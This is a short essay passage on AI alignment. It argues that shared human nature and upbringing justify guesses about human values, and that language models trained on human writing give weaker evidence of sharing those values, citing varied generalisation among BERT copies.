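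People's genomes meet these conditions fairly well. They are nearly identical, similar bodies interpret them, and nearly all children grow up among adults who feed and talk to them. If you know only that a stranger is human, you can guess that they dislike pain, enjoy some company and would probably love their children. Any of these guesses could be wrong, but the lives of billions of earlier people support them. Those lives would not support the same guesses if some other process read the same DNA.

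*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers a hypothetical AI that works like a brain, and takes people's innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point for its motives. The reasoning is that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too. Such an AI would share part of the human interpreter and some of its input, so its resemblance to people would be better evidence of similar behaviour than a written list of human values. But nobody yet knows what code would produce good social motives.

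Current language models learn from human writing through a process very unlike childhood, so having read the same books as us is weaker evidence that they share our values than it would be for another person. Even when two models have the same data and training process, that similarity is evidence about only some kinds of behaviour. The copies of BERT, for example, did about equally well on the standard test, but their scores differed on sentences with the subject and object swapped.
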